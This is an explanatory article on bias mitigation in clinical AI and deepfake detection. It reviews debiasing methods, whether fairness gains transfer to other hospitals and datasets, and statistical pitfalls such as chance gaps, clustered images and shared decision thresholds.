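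The researchers also used bootstrapping, which repeatedly redraws the data at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the average each time. They made 1,000 draws, and the P values almost certainly come from comparing one method's draws with another's. Because all the draws reuse the same data, making 10,000 of them would give a far smaller P value without adding any evidence.

If each comparison used 1,000 draws per method, the overlap between the two methods' draws can also be calculated from the reported P values. The last column gives the chance that a random draw for the apparently better method had a smaller external gap than a random draw for the other. A value of 50% would mean no difference.

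| Comparison | Reported P | Chance of a smaller gap |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest probe accuracy or smallest Boston gap | 9.60 × 10⁻⁹⁴ | 76% |
| Lowest probe AUROC or smallest Boston gap | 1.95 × 10⁻¹² | 59% |
| DANN or plain training | 1.86 × 10⁻¹¹⁷ | 80% |

A one-tailed test would usually require about 95%. DANN's 80% corresponds to a P value of roughly 0.2, which is not significant. Some settings have larger gaps than others whatever the method, so a better analysis would compare the methods within each setting, which a rank-sum test does not do. That comparison could give stronger support for DANN. The settings also share the same Boston networks and often the same patients, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent settings would.

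The advantage of low encoding also depends on how encoding is measured. Choosing by probe accuracy appeared to help considerably more than choosing by probe AUROC. A developer could reasonably use low encoding as one criterion, but these data do not show that it is a reliable rule.

DANN's result also differs from what theory would suggest. Parikh and colleagues proved that class-conditional invariance still holds when prevalence changes, while marginal invariance does not, so CDANN should do better than DANN. But Yang and colleagues found that the hospitals differed significantly in their images as well as their prevalences, so the theorem's assumptions probably did not hold. Either method may also fall well short of invariance in practice.

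Differences in method may help explain why these findings differ from MEDFAIR, in which Zong and colleagues found no method significantly better than the others on external data. MEDFAIR's main tests compared AUROC instead of error rates, left out DANN and set a strict standard for significance. Yang and colleagues might not have found a significantly better method either if they had used a similarly strict standard.

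### Why fairness fails to transfer

Schrouff and colleagues also show that a demographic-parity gap stays the same at a new site if the inputs have the same distribution within each group at both sites. If only the relative sizes of the groups differ, both this condition and the earlier one for equalized odds hold, so correcting either gap at the training site also corrects it at the new one, but hospitals usually differ in other ways too.

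Schrouff and colleagues developed a test to find which parts of the data have changed. Suppose a disease is more common at a new hospital whose patients are older. The test weights patients so that both hospitals have the same mix of ages, then compares disease rates. If the rates still differ, age does not fully explain the change. The same procedure can show whether images of patients with the same disease, age and sex differ between the hospitals. It needs some labelled data from the new hospital and relies on the researchers' assumptions about which variables affect which. With a small sample, it may miss a real change.

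They applied it to intensive care records from a Boston hospital. A network used a patient's first 24 hours of data to predict whether the stay would last more than three days. They trained the network on 17,641 patients from the general medical, surgical and trauma units, and tested it on 10,442 patients from two heart units.

The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both the general units and the heart units, but it affected different groups. For patients aged 45 to 64, accuracy was relatively low in the general units and relatively high in the heart units. The gap between the sexes grew from 1 to 2.7 points. Patients in the heart units were older and more often male, and their other illnesses and treatments differed even after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

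Schrouff and colleagues then adjusted the finished network's predictions to achieve equalized odds between age groups in the general units.

| Measure | General units, before | General units, after | Heart units, before | Heart units, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest accuracy gap between age groups | 7% | 0.8% | About 7% | 11.4% |
| Equalized-odds gap | Not stated | 0.00001 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

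The correction nearly eliminated both gaps in the general units, where it was made, but widened them in the heart units. A change that helps the 45-to-64 group where the model serves it poorly can increase the group's advantage where the model already serves it well. Adjusting for demographic parity instead nearly eliminated the parity gap in the general units but slightly increased it in the heart units, to 0.078.

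The experiment used post-processing, so it does not directly test methods that change the training. But those methods also rely on the relations between groups, inputs and labels in the training data. The correction failed to transfer between units of one hospital, so sharing a hospital, or even a records system, does not ensure that a correction will transfer.

A model could instead use only the inputs whose relation to the outcome stays the same at both sites, but in the intensive care data so much had changed that no usable inputs would have remained. Schrouff and colleagues recommend collecting data early from the places where a model will run, and first running the model there without letting its predictions affect care.

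### Adversarial training at other hospitals

*An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning* (Yang, Soltan and colleagues, 2023) tested debiasing at several British hospital groups. The network used blood tests and vital signs to predict whether patients arriving at an emergency department had COVID-19. An adversary was trained to identify each patient's ethnicity from the predicted risk and the true diagnosis, as in adversarial training for equalized odds.

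The training data came from Oxford: 114,957 patients from before the pandemic and 701 with COVID-19 from the first wave. With L_P for the predictor's loss and L_A for the adversary's, the predictor minimised

L_P + L_P / L_A − αL_A

The middle term is large when the adversary predicts ethnicity well, so it counteracts the adversary early in training and then shrinks. The researchers added it to start adversarial training in the right direction.

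They tested the network on 72,223 patients from Oxford's second wave and three other hospital groups. They measured fairness across several ethnic groups by the standard deviation of the groups' true positive rates and that of their false positive rates. Both would be zero under equalized odds. The table gives these standard deviations in percentage points.

| Hospital group | COVID-19 cases | True positive rate, plain | True positive rate, adversary | False positive rate, plain | False positive rate, adversary |
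|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 2,012 | 3.87 | 2.24 | 5.74 | 5.39 |
| Portsmouth | 2,005 | 4.90 | 4.80 | 3.61 | 3.61 |
| Birmingham | 439 | 9.85 | 9.75 | 5.10 | 3.87 |
| Bedfordshire | 144 | 9.64 | 9.54 | 10.39 | 9.70 |

The spread in true positive rates fell by 42% at Oxford but by only 1% to 2% at each of the other hospital groups. The spread in false positive rates fell most at Birmingham and did not change at Portsmouth. AUROC changed by at most 0.01. None of the spreads increased, so the results give no sign that the adversary did harm. However, most of the benefit for patients with COVID-19 was at the hospital group that supplied the training data.

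Even these small changes are uncertain because some groups were tiny. Bedfordshire had 13 patients of mixed ethnicity. If 12% of them had COVID-19, the same share as among all Bedfordshire patients, the true positive rate for that group depends on one or two people. "Not stated" also counted as an ethnic group and included 22% of Portsmouth's patients. The adversary also had little to learn from, since the training data contained only 25 Black and 22 South Asian patients with COVID-19.

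In another experiment, Yang, Soltan and colleagues used the hospital group as the sensitive attribute. The spread between hospital groups fell from 2.00 to 1.73 points for true positive rates and from 5.29 to 4.80 points for false positive rates. Because all four hospital groups supplied training data, the experiment shows that an adversary can make performance slightly more even across known hospitals but does not show whether it helps at a new one.

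Newer imaging methods have produced larger reported gains. *FairREAD* (2024) trains a network to discard demographic information from chest X-rays, then adds each patient's recorded attributes back in to avoid losing useful information. After training at Stanford, it beat the competing methods on Boston patients in both performance and fairness. The test covered two conditions and one external hospital. The method also requires every new patient's attributes.

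*AdFair-CLIP* (2025) applies adversarial training to a model that learns from X-rays paired with text. It reports the average improvement in five fairness measures over the same kind of model without debiasing. For race, the improvement was 44.1% when the model learned a task from a few examples and 31.9% in transfer learning, which adapts a trained model to new data. A competing method, FairCLIP, improved fairness by 33.8% without further training and by 14.1% in transfer learning. Both methods helped, but the gain depended on how the model was later used.

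Such tests remain uncommon in some areas of medicine. A 2026 review of 78 fetal ultrasound studies, *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification*, found that 27 tested models on data from a hospital that had not contributed training data. Accuracy on that data was typically 6.4 points lower. Eleven studies compared groups of mothers, and none tested a debiasing method prospectively. Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require external validation of clinical AI models.

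### Deepfake detection

Researchers who work on detecting deepfakes (forged images or videos of people) test on unfamiliar datasets much more routinely. New forgery methods appear often, so a detector that works only on the dataset it was trained on is of little use. Several recent studies also compare results across demographic groups in these tests. The main concern is false positives, where a detector flags a real person's face as fake.

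In *FairReL*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on the FaceForensics++ dataset and tested them on three others. They compared six groups defined by sex and race, and set the decision threshold using only data from FaceForensics++. This is closer to real use than choosing a new threshold for each dataset.

Their method freezes most of the parameters of the image model CLIP and isolates what the small trainable part adds to the representation. It penalises differences between demographic groups' averages in this added part, separately for real and fake faces. Another penalty reduces differences in how strongly the groups' images activate coarse and fine patterns, because skin tone and face shape tend to appear as coarse patterns and forgery errors as fine ones.

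The table compares methods applied to the same starting network. AUROC is out of 100, and the gap is the largest difference between any two groups in either the true or false positive rate, in percentage points.

| Method | Celeb-DF, AUROC | Celeb-DF, gap | DFD, AUROC | DFD, gap | DFDC, AUROC | DFDC, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 78.5 | 13.4 | 84.2 | 15.1 | 65.1 | 40.3 |
| Adversary with gradient reversal | 77.9 | 12.6 | 83.6 | 14.1 | 64.2 | 38.9 |
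| Matching averages in the whole representation | 78.8 | 12.4 | 84.4 | 13.8 | 66.0 | 38.4 |
| FairReL | 80.6 | 7.0 | 86.1 | 9.0 | 66.3 | 30.0 |

The adversary narrowed the gaps by about one point and slightly lowered AUROC on every dataset. FairReL narrowed them much more and improved AUROC. Its benefit also extended beyond the training collection, FaceForensics++. A score for unequal false positive rates fell by 25% on held-out data from that collection and by 26% to 48% on the other three.

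When Lu and colleagues removed the condition that groups be compared only within the same true label, AUROC on Celeb-DF fell from 80.6 to 77.3, below the result without debiasing. FairReL still left a 30-point gap on DFDC, where the detector was not very accurate for any group.

Debiasing may generalise more easily in deepfake detection than in diagnosis. A person's race or sex has no obvious bearing on whether a video of them is fake, so most links between group and label in the training data probably arose accidentally when the dataset was assembled. Training a model not to rely on these links should help on other datasets too. In medicine, some links between group and disease are real, and they can differ between hospitals.

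Theory also gives the most reason to expect transfer when only the demographic mix changes. *FairForensics* (2026) trained detectors on either balanced or unbalanced numbers of faces from each combination of demographic attributes. Balanced training generally gave fairer results, whether or not the test set was balanced. The test sets came from the same source as the training data, so mainly the demographic mix changed.

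In *Fair Deepfake Detectors Can Generalize*, Cheng, Guo and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that increasing a detector's fairness can itself improve its performance on new forgeries, after accounting for the data distribution and model size. Their method, DAID, gives more weight to rare groups and draws together the representations of faces with the same label from different groups. It improved both fairness and detection on three benchmarks from outside the training collection.

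An independent test gave mixed results. In *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection*, Brown and Russell (2026) trained detectors on several kinds of forgery from FaceForensics++ and tested them on a kind left out of training. They call this a cross-dataset test, although all the videos came from one collection. The combined gap adds the largest difference between groups in false positive rate to the largest difference in true positive rate, so it can reach 200 percentage points.

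| Network and method | AUROC | Combined gap | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger network, no debiasing | 0.581 | 58 points | 31% |
| Larger network, DAID | 0.621 | 50 points | 18% |
| Larger network, Face-Feature Tuning | 0.598 | 96 points | 42% |
| Smaller network, no debiasing | 0.524 | 107 points | 28% |
| Smaller network, DAID | 0.523 | 124 points | 28% |
| Smaller network, Face-Feature Tuning | 0.549 | 87 points | 36% |
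| Smaller network, DAG-FDD | 0.508 | 22 points | 50% |

On the larger network, DAID improved AUROC and narrowed the gap, but accuracy in the worst-off group fell by 13 points. On the smaller network, it left AUROC unchanged and widened the gap.

Brown and Russell's own method, Face-Feature Tuning, leaves the detector unchanged and trains a small additional network to correct its scores, using a face-recognition model's description of each face instead of demographic labels. On the larger detector, it raised overall accuracy from 41% to 64% but widened the combined gap. AUROC hardly changed, so most of the extra accuracy must have come from moving scores across the threshold rather than from telling real and fake faces apart better.

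DAG-FDD, which concentrates training on the examples with the highest losses, had by far the smallest gap on the smaller network, but its AUROC was 0.508, so it ranked real and fake faces almost at random. A detector that guesses at the same rate for every group has no gap, and Brown and Russell warn that such a collapse can look like an improvement in fairness. The risk is greatest on unfamiliar data, where even a detector trained without debiasing may be little better than guessing.

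## Results across clinical tasks

Most of the tests at other hospitals used chest X-rays, but researchers have tried to reduce demographic bias in many areas of medicine. For *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025) searched the literature up to September 2024 and found 467 papers. Of these, 200 only looked for bias and 267 also tried to reduce it.

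| Point of intervention | Papers | Share of the 267 | Most common approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| During training | 176 | 65.9% | Fairness constraints or penalties (73 papers) |
| Training data | 96 | 36.0% | Resampling, reweighing or augmentation (82 papers) |
| Outputs | 31 | 11.6% | A separate threshold for each group (19 papers) |

The shares add up to more than 100% because 30 papers used more than one kind of method. Only 25 papers tried to filter demographic information out of a representation, often with an adversary.

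Some clinical fields have almost no research on fairness. An earlier review counted about 200 studies of AI in oral health, but Liu and colleagues found only one that examined fairness. Two-thirds of the 467 papers used only public datasets. Of the 241 public datasets, 226 appeared in fewer than five papers, so researchers can rarely compare different teams' results on the same data. Every study analysed existing records rather than following new patients.

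*Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies of methods for reducing bias, published up to November 2022. Thirty reported that their method reduced bias, three reported that it was ineffective and two found no effect. All the methods that changed the training data or the training itself were among those reported to reduce bias.

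The 86% success rate is hard to reconcile with the benchmarks. In NH-Fair, debiasing improved test performance in both groups in only about a quarter of cases. The two figures count different things, and the studies in the review also set their own standards for success. None asked patients or doctors how large a reduction in bias would matter. Gadhoumi and colleagues suspect publication bias, which arises when researchers are more likely to publish positive results. None of the 35 studies tested a model in clinical use, and neither review reports how many studies included an external test.

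### Cardiac MRI and a remedy based on the cause

Doctors outline the heart's chambers and muscle on MRI scans to measure how well it pumps. Networks can automate this task, called segmentation, but several studies found that their outlines were less accurate for Black people when most of the training scans came from White people. One of these teams looked for the cause and found that the two groups' images differed mainly outside the heart. The obvious remedy was to crop the images to little more than the heart.

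Lee, Puyol-Anton and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation*, compared cropping with general debiasing methods. To produce a large gap between the two groups, they trained networks on scans of 4,221 White and 15 Black participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Hospitals don't know in advance exactly where the heart is in a scan, so one network roughly outlines the heart, the software crops the image around that outline, and a second network draws the final outline.

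The table gives the median Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the network's outline and an expert's, divided by the sum of the two areas. A perfect match scores 1. The same-source test used 469 White and 223 Black participants from UK Biobank. The external test used 30 White and 54 Black patients with suspected high blood pressure at a London hospital.

| Training | UK Biobank, White | UK Biobank, Black | London, White | London, Black |
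|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole images, plain | 0.896 | 0.846 | 0.886 | 0.879 |
| Whole images, oversampling | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.885 | 0.872 |
| Cropped images, plain | 0.959 | 0.937 | 0.917 | 0.903 |
| Cropped images, oversampling | 0.958 | 0.941 | 0.928 | 0.920 |

In UK Biobank, oversampling nearly closed the gap on whole images, even though it only repeated scans of the same 15 people. It also improved results for other ethnic groups that were absent from the training data. Cropping alone left a larger gap than oversampling alone, but it gave better results for both groups, and much better results for Black participants. A developer who looked only at the gap would therefore have chosen the worse method.

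Reweighing lowered the score on whole images to 0.831 for Black participants and 0.891 for White participants. It weighted errors on Black participants about 281 times as heavily as errors on White participants. On average this gives the groups equal influence, as oversampling does, but the few training batches that contained a Black participant may have changed the network too abruptly. GroupDRO raised the score for Black participants to 0.865, but this comparison is less reliable because GroupDRO used a different loss from the other methods.

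The external test in London provides little evidence about whether the narrower gap carries over, because the plain network had no significant gap there. Oversampling on whole images slightly widened the gap, from 0.007 to 0.012. Cropping improved the outlines for both groups, so its gain in accuracy carried over, but it left a gap of 0.014, which adding oversampling reduced to 0.008. With only 84 patients, these differences could easily be due to chance.

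It is also unclear why cropping around the first network's rough outline worked better in UK Biobank than cropping around the expert's outline, which gave scores of 0.917 for White and 0.888 for Black participants. Lee and colleagues suggest that the rough outline was larger and so preserved useful context, but in London, plain training with the expert's outline worked better, with scores of 0.931 and 0.916.

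An earlier study of eye disease, *Fairer AI in ophthalmology via implicit fairness learning* (2024), also used medical knowledge in place of a fairness penalty. Its network learned the diagnoses and also learned to use visible features of the retina connected with disease. It was more accurate and significantly fairer than a standard network that learned only the diagnoses.

### Pneumonia and the two kinds of error

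Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk (2026), in *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, tried to reduce differences between the sexes in a network that detects pneumonia. They used a public collection of 26,684 chest X-rays and combined sex-balanced sampling with an adversary. The test set contained 250 men and 250 women with pneumonia, and 250 of each without it. They used one decision threshold for both sexes.

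| Patients | Men, plain | Men, debiased | Women, plain | Women, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia detected, out of 250 | 205 | 215 | 200 | 201 |
| False alarms, out of 250 | 55 | 63 | 73 | 69 |

The difference in false alarms between men and women fell from 18 patients to 6, but two-thirds of that change came from extra false alarms in men. The difference in detected cases grew from 5 patients to 14. In men, the debiased network detected more pneumonia but also raised more false alarms, as a lower threshold for men would have done. In women, it detected slightly more pneumonia and raised slightly fewer false alarms.

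The AUROC gap between the sexes fell from 0.045 to 0.026. After debiasing, the 95% intervals for the gaps in AUROC, sensitivity (the share of pneumonia cases detected) and specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly cleared) all included zero. But the specificity interval was still consistent with an advantage for men of up to 9.9 percentage points. The sensitivity gap was not significant before debiasing either, so its apparent increase from 2.0 to 5.6 points may also be due to chance.

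The adversary alone narrowed the AUROC gap the most, to 0.003, compared with 0.027 for balanced sampling alone and 0.026 for the two together. Haupt and colleagues preferred the combination because it had the highest overall AUROC. The intervals around these gaps overlap widely, so the order could change in another test.

The researchers also looked for a cause using Grad-CAM, which roughly maps the image areas that influenced a prediction. On average, 64.7% of the highlighted signal lay inside the lungs for men and 60.8% for women, but only 42.0% for false alarms in women. The network may therefore have relied on features outside the lungs that differ between the sexes, such as soft tissue. But Grad-CAM is imprecise, and the researchers, unlike those in the cardiac study, did not test this explanation by removing those areas.

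Which gap matters more depends on how a hospital uses the network. AuntMinnieEurope's *Fairness-aware training improves pneumonia AI performance across sexes* (2026) notes that missed cases may do more harm when the software decides whose scan a doctor reads first, while false alarms can lead to unnecessary scans and antibiotics when it supports a diagnosis. Half of the test patients had pneumonia, a much higher share than in most real uses. Where the disease is rarer, false alarms make up more of the errors. All the X-rays came from one American collection, so the results don't show how the network would perform at other hospitals.

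### Skin lesions in three datasets

Repeating an experiment on several datasets can show whether a method works consistently, even if no model trained on one is tested on another. Rocha and Krohling (2026) did this for skin cancer in *The Impact of Bias Mitigation on Fairness and Accuracy*, using 1,474 lesions from Brazil, 1,163 from a hospital in Buenos Aires and 913 from two American centres. An image network estimated the probability that each lesion was malignant. A second, smaller model combined this estimate with clinical data such as age and lesion size.

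They applied debiasing only to the second stage, so the image network kept whatever bias it had. They compared three methods:

- resampling, with the same target as reweighing;
- an adversarial autoencoder, which rebuilds the patient's data while hiding the sensitive attribute;
- a correction of the finished scores, which changes them as little as possible while making the groups' averages nearly equal.

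The table gives the gaps between the sexes, in percentage points, when the second model is a small neural network. The detection gap is the difference in true positive rates.

| Method | Brazil, parity | Brazil, detection | Argentina, parity | Argentina, detection | US, parity | US, detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 9.5 | 8.3 | 16.3 | 13.7 | 13.2 | 5.3 |
| Resampling | 10.3 | 9.8 | 15.9 | 12.3 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
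| Adversarial autoencoder | 11.1 | 9.6 | 15.9 | 9.3 | 11.2 | 8.7 |
| Score correction | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 8.6 | 0.7 | 8.5 |

Score correction targets the parity gap and almost eliminated it in all three datasets. The detection gap, which it does not target, narrowed in two datasets and widened in the third. Resampling and the autoencoder had no consistent effect on either gap. The researchers tuned the settings for all three methods together and then reused them for each method alone, which may have disadvantaged the autoencoder.

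Score correction also reduced balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of malignant and benign lesions that the model classifies correctly, from 83.7% to 81.8% in Brazil and from 83.9% to 79.2% in Argentina. In the American data it stayed at about 69%. Rocha and Krohling note that some skin cancers are more common in one sex. Equal rates of positive calls may therefore be the wrong goal. However, their overall ranking of the methods gave equal weight to every measure, including two versions of demographic parity, which favours a correction designed to achieve parity.

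Only the Brazilian data allowed a test of skin type, because the other two datasets included nobody with the two darkest types. Without debiasing, the detection gap between lighter and darker skin was 19.5 points, much larger than the gap between the sexes. Score correction reduced it to 8.4 points, with a standard deviation of 6.0 points between runs. Skin type therefore has less data than the other attributes, although evidence about it matters most. Each test set had only about 150 to 300 lesions, and no model trained on one dataset was tested on another.

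### Hospital readmission across racial groups

Some hospitals try to predict which patients will soon return so that they can offer them extra care. In *Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records*, Lu and Xu (2026) used records of patients with diabetes from 130 American hospitals to predict whether a patient would return within 30 days. They trained their model on one racial group at a time and tested it on the other three.

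The method has two parts. A diffusion model generates extra records for the training group, and the predictor then learns a representation in which real and generated records look similar. This is meant to keep patterns that hold across groups and discard those that don't. The table compares the full method with the same predictor without either part. AUROC and accuracy are averages over the three test groups, calculated from the paper's results.

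| Training group | Records | AUROC, before | AUROC, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after | Parity gap, before | Parity gap, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 641 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 11% | 45% | 23 points | 8 points |
| Hispanic | 2,037 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 47% | 85% | 20 points | 7 points |
| African American | 19,210 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 72% | 74% | 21 points | 7 points |
| White | 76,099 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 40% | 66% | 22 points | 7 points |

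The parity gap fell by about two-thirds in every case, and accuracy often rose sharply. However, AUROC hardly changed, so the model ranked patients by risk only slightly better. Most of the extra accuracy must have come from moving scores across the fixed threshold of 0.5. After training on Asian patients, the model still misclassified more than half of the patients in every other group, so its smaller parity gap has little practical value.

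The method generates records to make up for a shortage of data, but AUROC rose least after training on the smallest group and most after training on the largest. The generated records apparently could not replace real ones.

The comparison with competing methods is even weaker evidence. Those methods had AUROCs of 0.34 to 0.51, so most did worse than guessing, which suggests a fault in how they were trained or tested. The reported gains are also inconsistent. The abstract gives an average accuracy gain of about 1.5 percentage points, but the detailed results imply about 25 points over the model's own baseline.

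All the patients came from the same set of hospitals, so the experiment tests the effect of changing the racial group but not the hospital. The test is harsher than ordinary practice, because a hospital with records from several racial groups would normally train on all of them.

### Pathology and foundation models

Pathologists diagnose cancer from microscope slides of tissue. They cannot tell a patient's race from a slide, but networks can often extract demographic information from one. In December 2025, a team led by researchers at Harvard Medical School published tests of four standard pathology models. According to Dark Daily, the models' accuracy differed by race, gender or age in nearly 30% of diagnostic tasks.

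The team then developed FAIR-Path, which uses a form of fair supervised contrastive learning. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026), a review, reports that FAIR-Path reduced performance disparities by up to 88.5%. This is one of the largest reductions for any clinical task, but it is a best-case figure. It also does not show whether the gap shrank because diagnoses improved for the worse-served group or because they worsened for the better-served group (levelling down).

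A study of written pathology reports found no comparable benefit. In *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models* (2026), a network predicted where in the body a cancer had started. The researchers found few features that helped to predict both the cancer site and the patient's race, and those features mattered much more for predicting the site. Removing them changed the F1 score by at most 1.1 points for White, Black and Asian patients, probably because the network had made little use of racial information. The other racial groups were too small for a clear answer.

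Another proposed remedy is to start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on a huge dataset and adaptable to many tasks. In 2024, researchers led by Mass General Brigham found that such models partly reduced demographic gaps in pathology. *FairMedFM*, a wider benchmark from the same year, tested 20 foundation models on 17 medical image datasets. It found that gaps persisted across models and that existing debiasing methods had limited effect.

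Later tests also give little reason to expect that scale alone will fix demographic bias. These include Yang and colleagues' comparison of a chest X-ray model with radiologists, and NH-Fair's tests of general-purpose models.

### What the successful cases share

Across these tasks, a method usually improved the measure it targeted but often did not improve others. Score correction on skin lesions equalised positive calls but did not consistently equalise detection, and the pneumonia network reduced one error gap while another grew. NH-Fair's results on skin images show the same pattern. This pattern is the best-supported conclusion from this group of studies because it recurs with different data and methods.

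The medical relevance of the sensitive attribute probably also matters. A person's race does not change where the edge of the heart lies in an image, so a segmentation network loses no useful information by treating the groups alike. In the cardiac study, oversampling on whole images lowered the score for White participants by only 0.002. Sex, however, is related to the risk of some skin cancers, and correcting for parity made skin diagnoses less accurate in two of the three datasets. The theorems on prevalence predict this difference. But the two studies used different methods, so comparing them cannot show how much of the difference comes from the attribute.

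Knowing the cause of a gap also seems to help. Cropping improved the heart outlines for both groups, and Alloula and colleagues' pacemaker experiment showed that methods work better when the training groups match the shortcut. It is less certain that a remedy based on the cause will keep a gap narrow at a new hospital. Lee and colleagues propose such remedies to avoid the poor transfer that others found with chest X-rays, but the gap in their external data was too small to test this.

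It is hard to predict how many patients from a group are enough. Fifteen Black participants were enough for oversampling to work in the cardiac study, but 641 Asian patients were too few for useful readmission predictions, possibly because an expert's outline labels every point in an image, whereas a readmission record gives a single yes or no. How easy a group's cases are to judge may also matter. In Raumanns and colleagues' experiments with deliberately skewed skin data, balancing patients' ages did not remove the gap between older and younger patients.

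Label quality could explain some of the differences between tasks, but none of these studies varied it. The experts who outlined the hearts in the UK Biobank scans did not know the participants' ethnicity, and each received a random selection of scans, so systematic errors against one group are unlikely. Readmission is a less direct measure of health. A patient who becomes ill again but cannot get to a hospital counts as someone who did not need to return. If that happens more often in one racial group, a model can match the recorded outcomes equally well in every group and still underestimate that group's need for care.

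## Gaps that come from chance or from the decision threshold

Retraining a network makes sense when a gap is real and comes from what the network has learned. Some measured gaps are due only to chance in which patients are in the test set. Others appear because the same decision threshold applies to groups whose scores lie at different levels, and a developer can change the threshold without retraining the network.

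### Chance gaps

Suppose a model detects 80% of ill patients in every group in the long run, and a researcher tests it on 100 ill patients from each group. Each measured rate will typically be off by about four percentage points, too high in some groups and too low in others. The usual summary, the gap between the best and worst groups, then compares the luckiest group with the unluckiest. The table gives the approximate average gap, in percentage points, that chance alone produces.

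| Ill patients per group | 2 groups | 4 groups | 10 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9.0 | 16.5 | 24.6 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 8.2 | 12.3 |
| 400 | 2.3 | 4.1 | 6.2 |

Halving the gap that arises by chance takes four times as many patients. Dividing the same patients into more groups widens the gap, both because each group is smaller and because there are more of them.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways of summarising differences between groups, and all six overstated the true differences. For the variance between groups, they derived the exact size of the error:

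average measured variance = true variance + average of σ²

Here σ is the standard error of a group's measured rate. With 100 ill patients per group, σ is four points, so the measured variance averages 16 even though the true variance is zero. Subtracting the second term corrects the estimate.

Calculating a confidence interval for the result is harder. The usual bootstrap resamples people from the test data, which adds a second round of sampling error to the one already in the data. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups on which a model performed equally well, so the true variance between groups was zero. In 1,000 repetitions, the ordinary 95% bootstrap interval never included zero, while an interval corrected for both rounds of error included it more than 99% of the time. On the Adult income data, ordinary intervals suggested that true positive rates differed between racial groups and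 between age groups, but both corrected intervals included zero.

Retraining a model to close a gap that arose by chance may reduce accuracy without any benefit. An unusually large gap of this kind also tends to shrink on new patients even if nobody changes the model, which can make a useless method look effective.

### Several images from one patient

Hospitals often X-ray the same patient repeatedly. The Boston test set that Lotfinia and colleagues used has 44,636 images of 11,179 patients, about four each. If something in a patient's chest causes a false alarm on one image, it will probably cause one on the others too. In the extreme case, where all of a patient's images get the same call, four images give no more information than one, and the gap expected from chance is twice what it would be if the images were independent.

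Lotfinia and colleagues measured the effect by resampling whole patients, with all their images, and comparing the result with a calculation that treated every image as independent. Resampling patients typically made the gap expected by chance 2.10 times as large for false positive rates, 1.44 times for true positive rates and 1.18 times for AUROC.

They then shuffled the recorded races among the patients, so that any difference between the groups was due to chance. A sound test should find a significant gap in about 5% of such shuffles. For false positive rates, the test that redrew patients found one 5.2% of the time, and the test that counted images found one 52% of the time.

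### Equal ranking with unequal error rates

A gap can also be real even when the model distinguishes ill patients from healthy ones equally well in both groups. In this example, each group has five ill and five healthy patients, and every score in group 2 is 0.2 lower than the corresponding score in group 1.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of ill patients | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 |
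| Scores of healthy patients | 0.55, 0.5, 0.45, 0.3, 0.25 | 0.35, 0.3, 0.25, 0.1, 0.05 |
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Ill patients detected at a threshold of 0.5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| False alarms at a threshold of 0.5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

In each group, the ill patient scores higher in 22 of the 25 possible pairs of an ill and a healthy patient, so the AUROCs are equal. At the shared threshold, the model misses more ill patients in group 2 than in group 1 but raises fewer false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 for group 2 alone gives both groups four detected cases and two false alarms. Raising the threshold to 0.7 for group 1 instead would also equalise the rates, but the model would miss one more ill patient in that group, so changing thresholds can also level down.

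In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) found this pattern in a network trained on the Boston X-rays. They set one threshold per label for all patients, then resampled the test set to match the racial groups in size, age and prevalence.

| | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No finding", AUROC | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
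| "No finding", true positive rate | 75% | 74% | 80% |
| "No finding", false positive rate | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| The same after resampling | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Fluid around the lungs, AUROC | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Fluid around the lungs, true positive rate | 84% | 84% | 79% |
| Fluid around the lungs, false positive rate | 22% | 20% | 15% |
| The same after resampling | 22% | 22% | 16% |

The network labelled Black patients as healthy more often, whether or not they were, and reported fluid less often. Differences in age and prevalence seem to account for most of the "no finding" gap but little of the gap for fluid. A network trained at Stanford also had a 25% false positive rate for "no finding" among Black patients in Boston, so the gap did not depend on the Boston training data.

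Two other studies support this conclusion. In *meval*, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) kept one X-ray per patient and found a significant racial gap in false positives for "no finding" but none in AUROC. In the vision-language model that Yang and colleagues compared with radiologists, groups with more false positives for "no finding" tended to have fewer false negatives.

### The same test on 416 models

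Each of these studies covered only one or two networks. Lotfinia and colleagues froze nine publicly available image encoders and trained a simple last layer on each encoder for each of 13 findings, which gave 117 models. Each model had a single threshold, chosen to detect 80% of positive images in the validation data. The table shows the gaps between the racial groups with the best and worst results within each hospital.

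| | Boston | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Median AUROC gap | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| Median chance gap in AUROC | 0.046 | 0.033 |
| Models with a significant AUROC gap | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Median gap in false positive rates | 11.8 points | 5.9 points |
| Median chance gap in false positive rates | 3.8 points | 2.9 points |
| Models with a significant gap in false positive rates | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |

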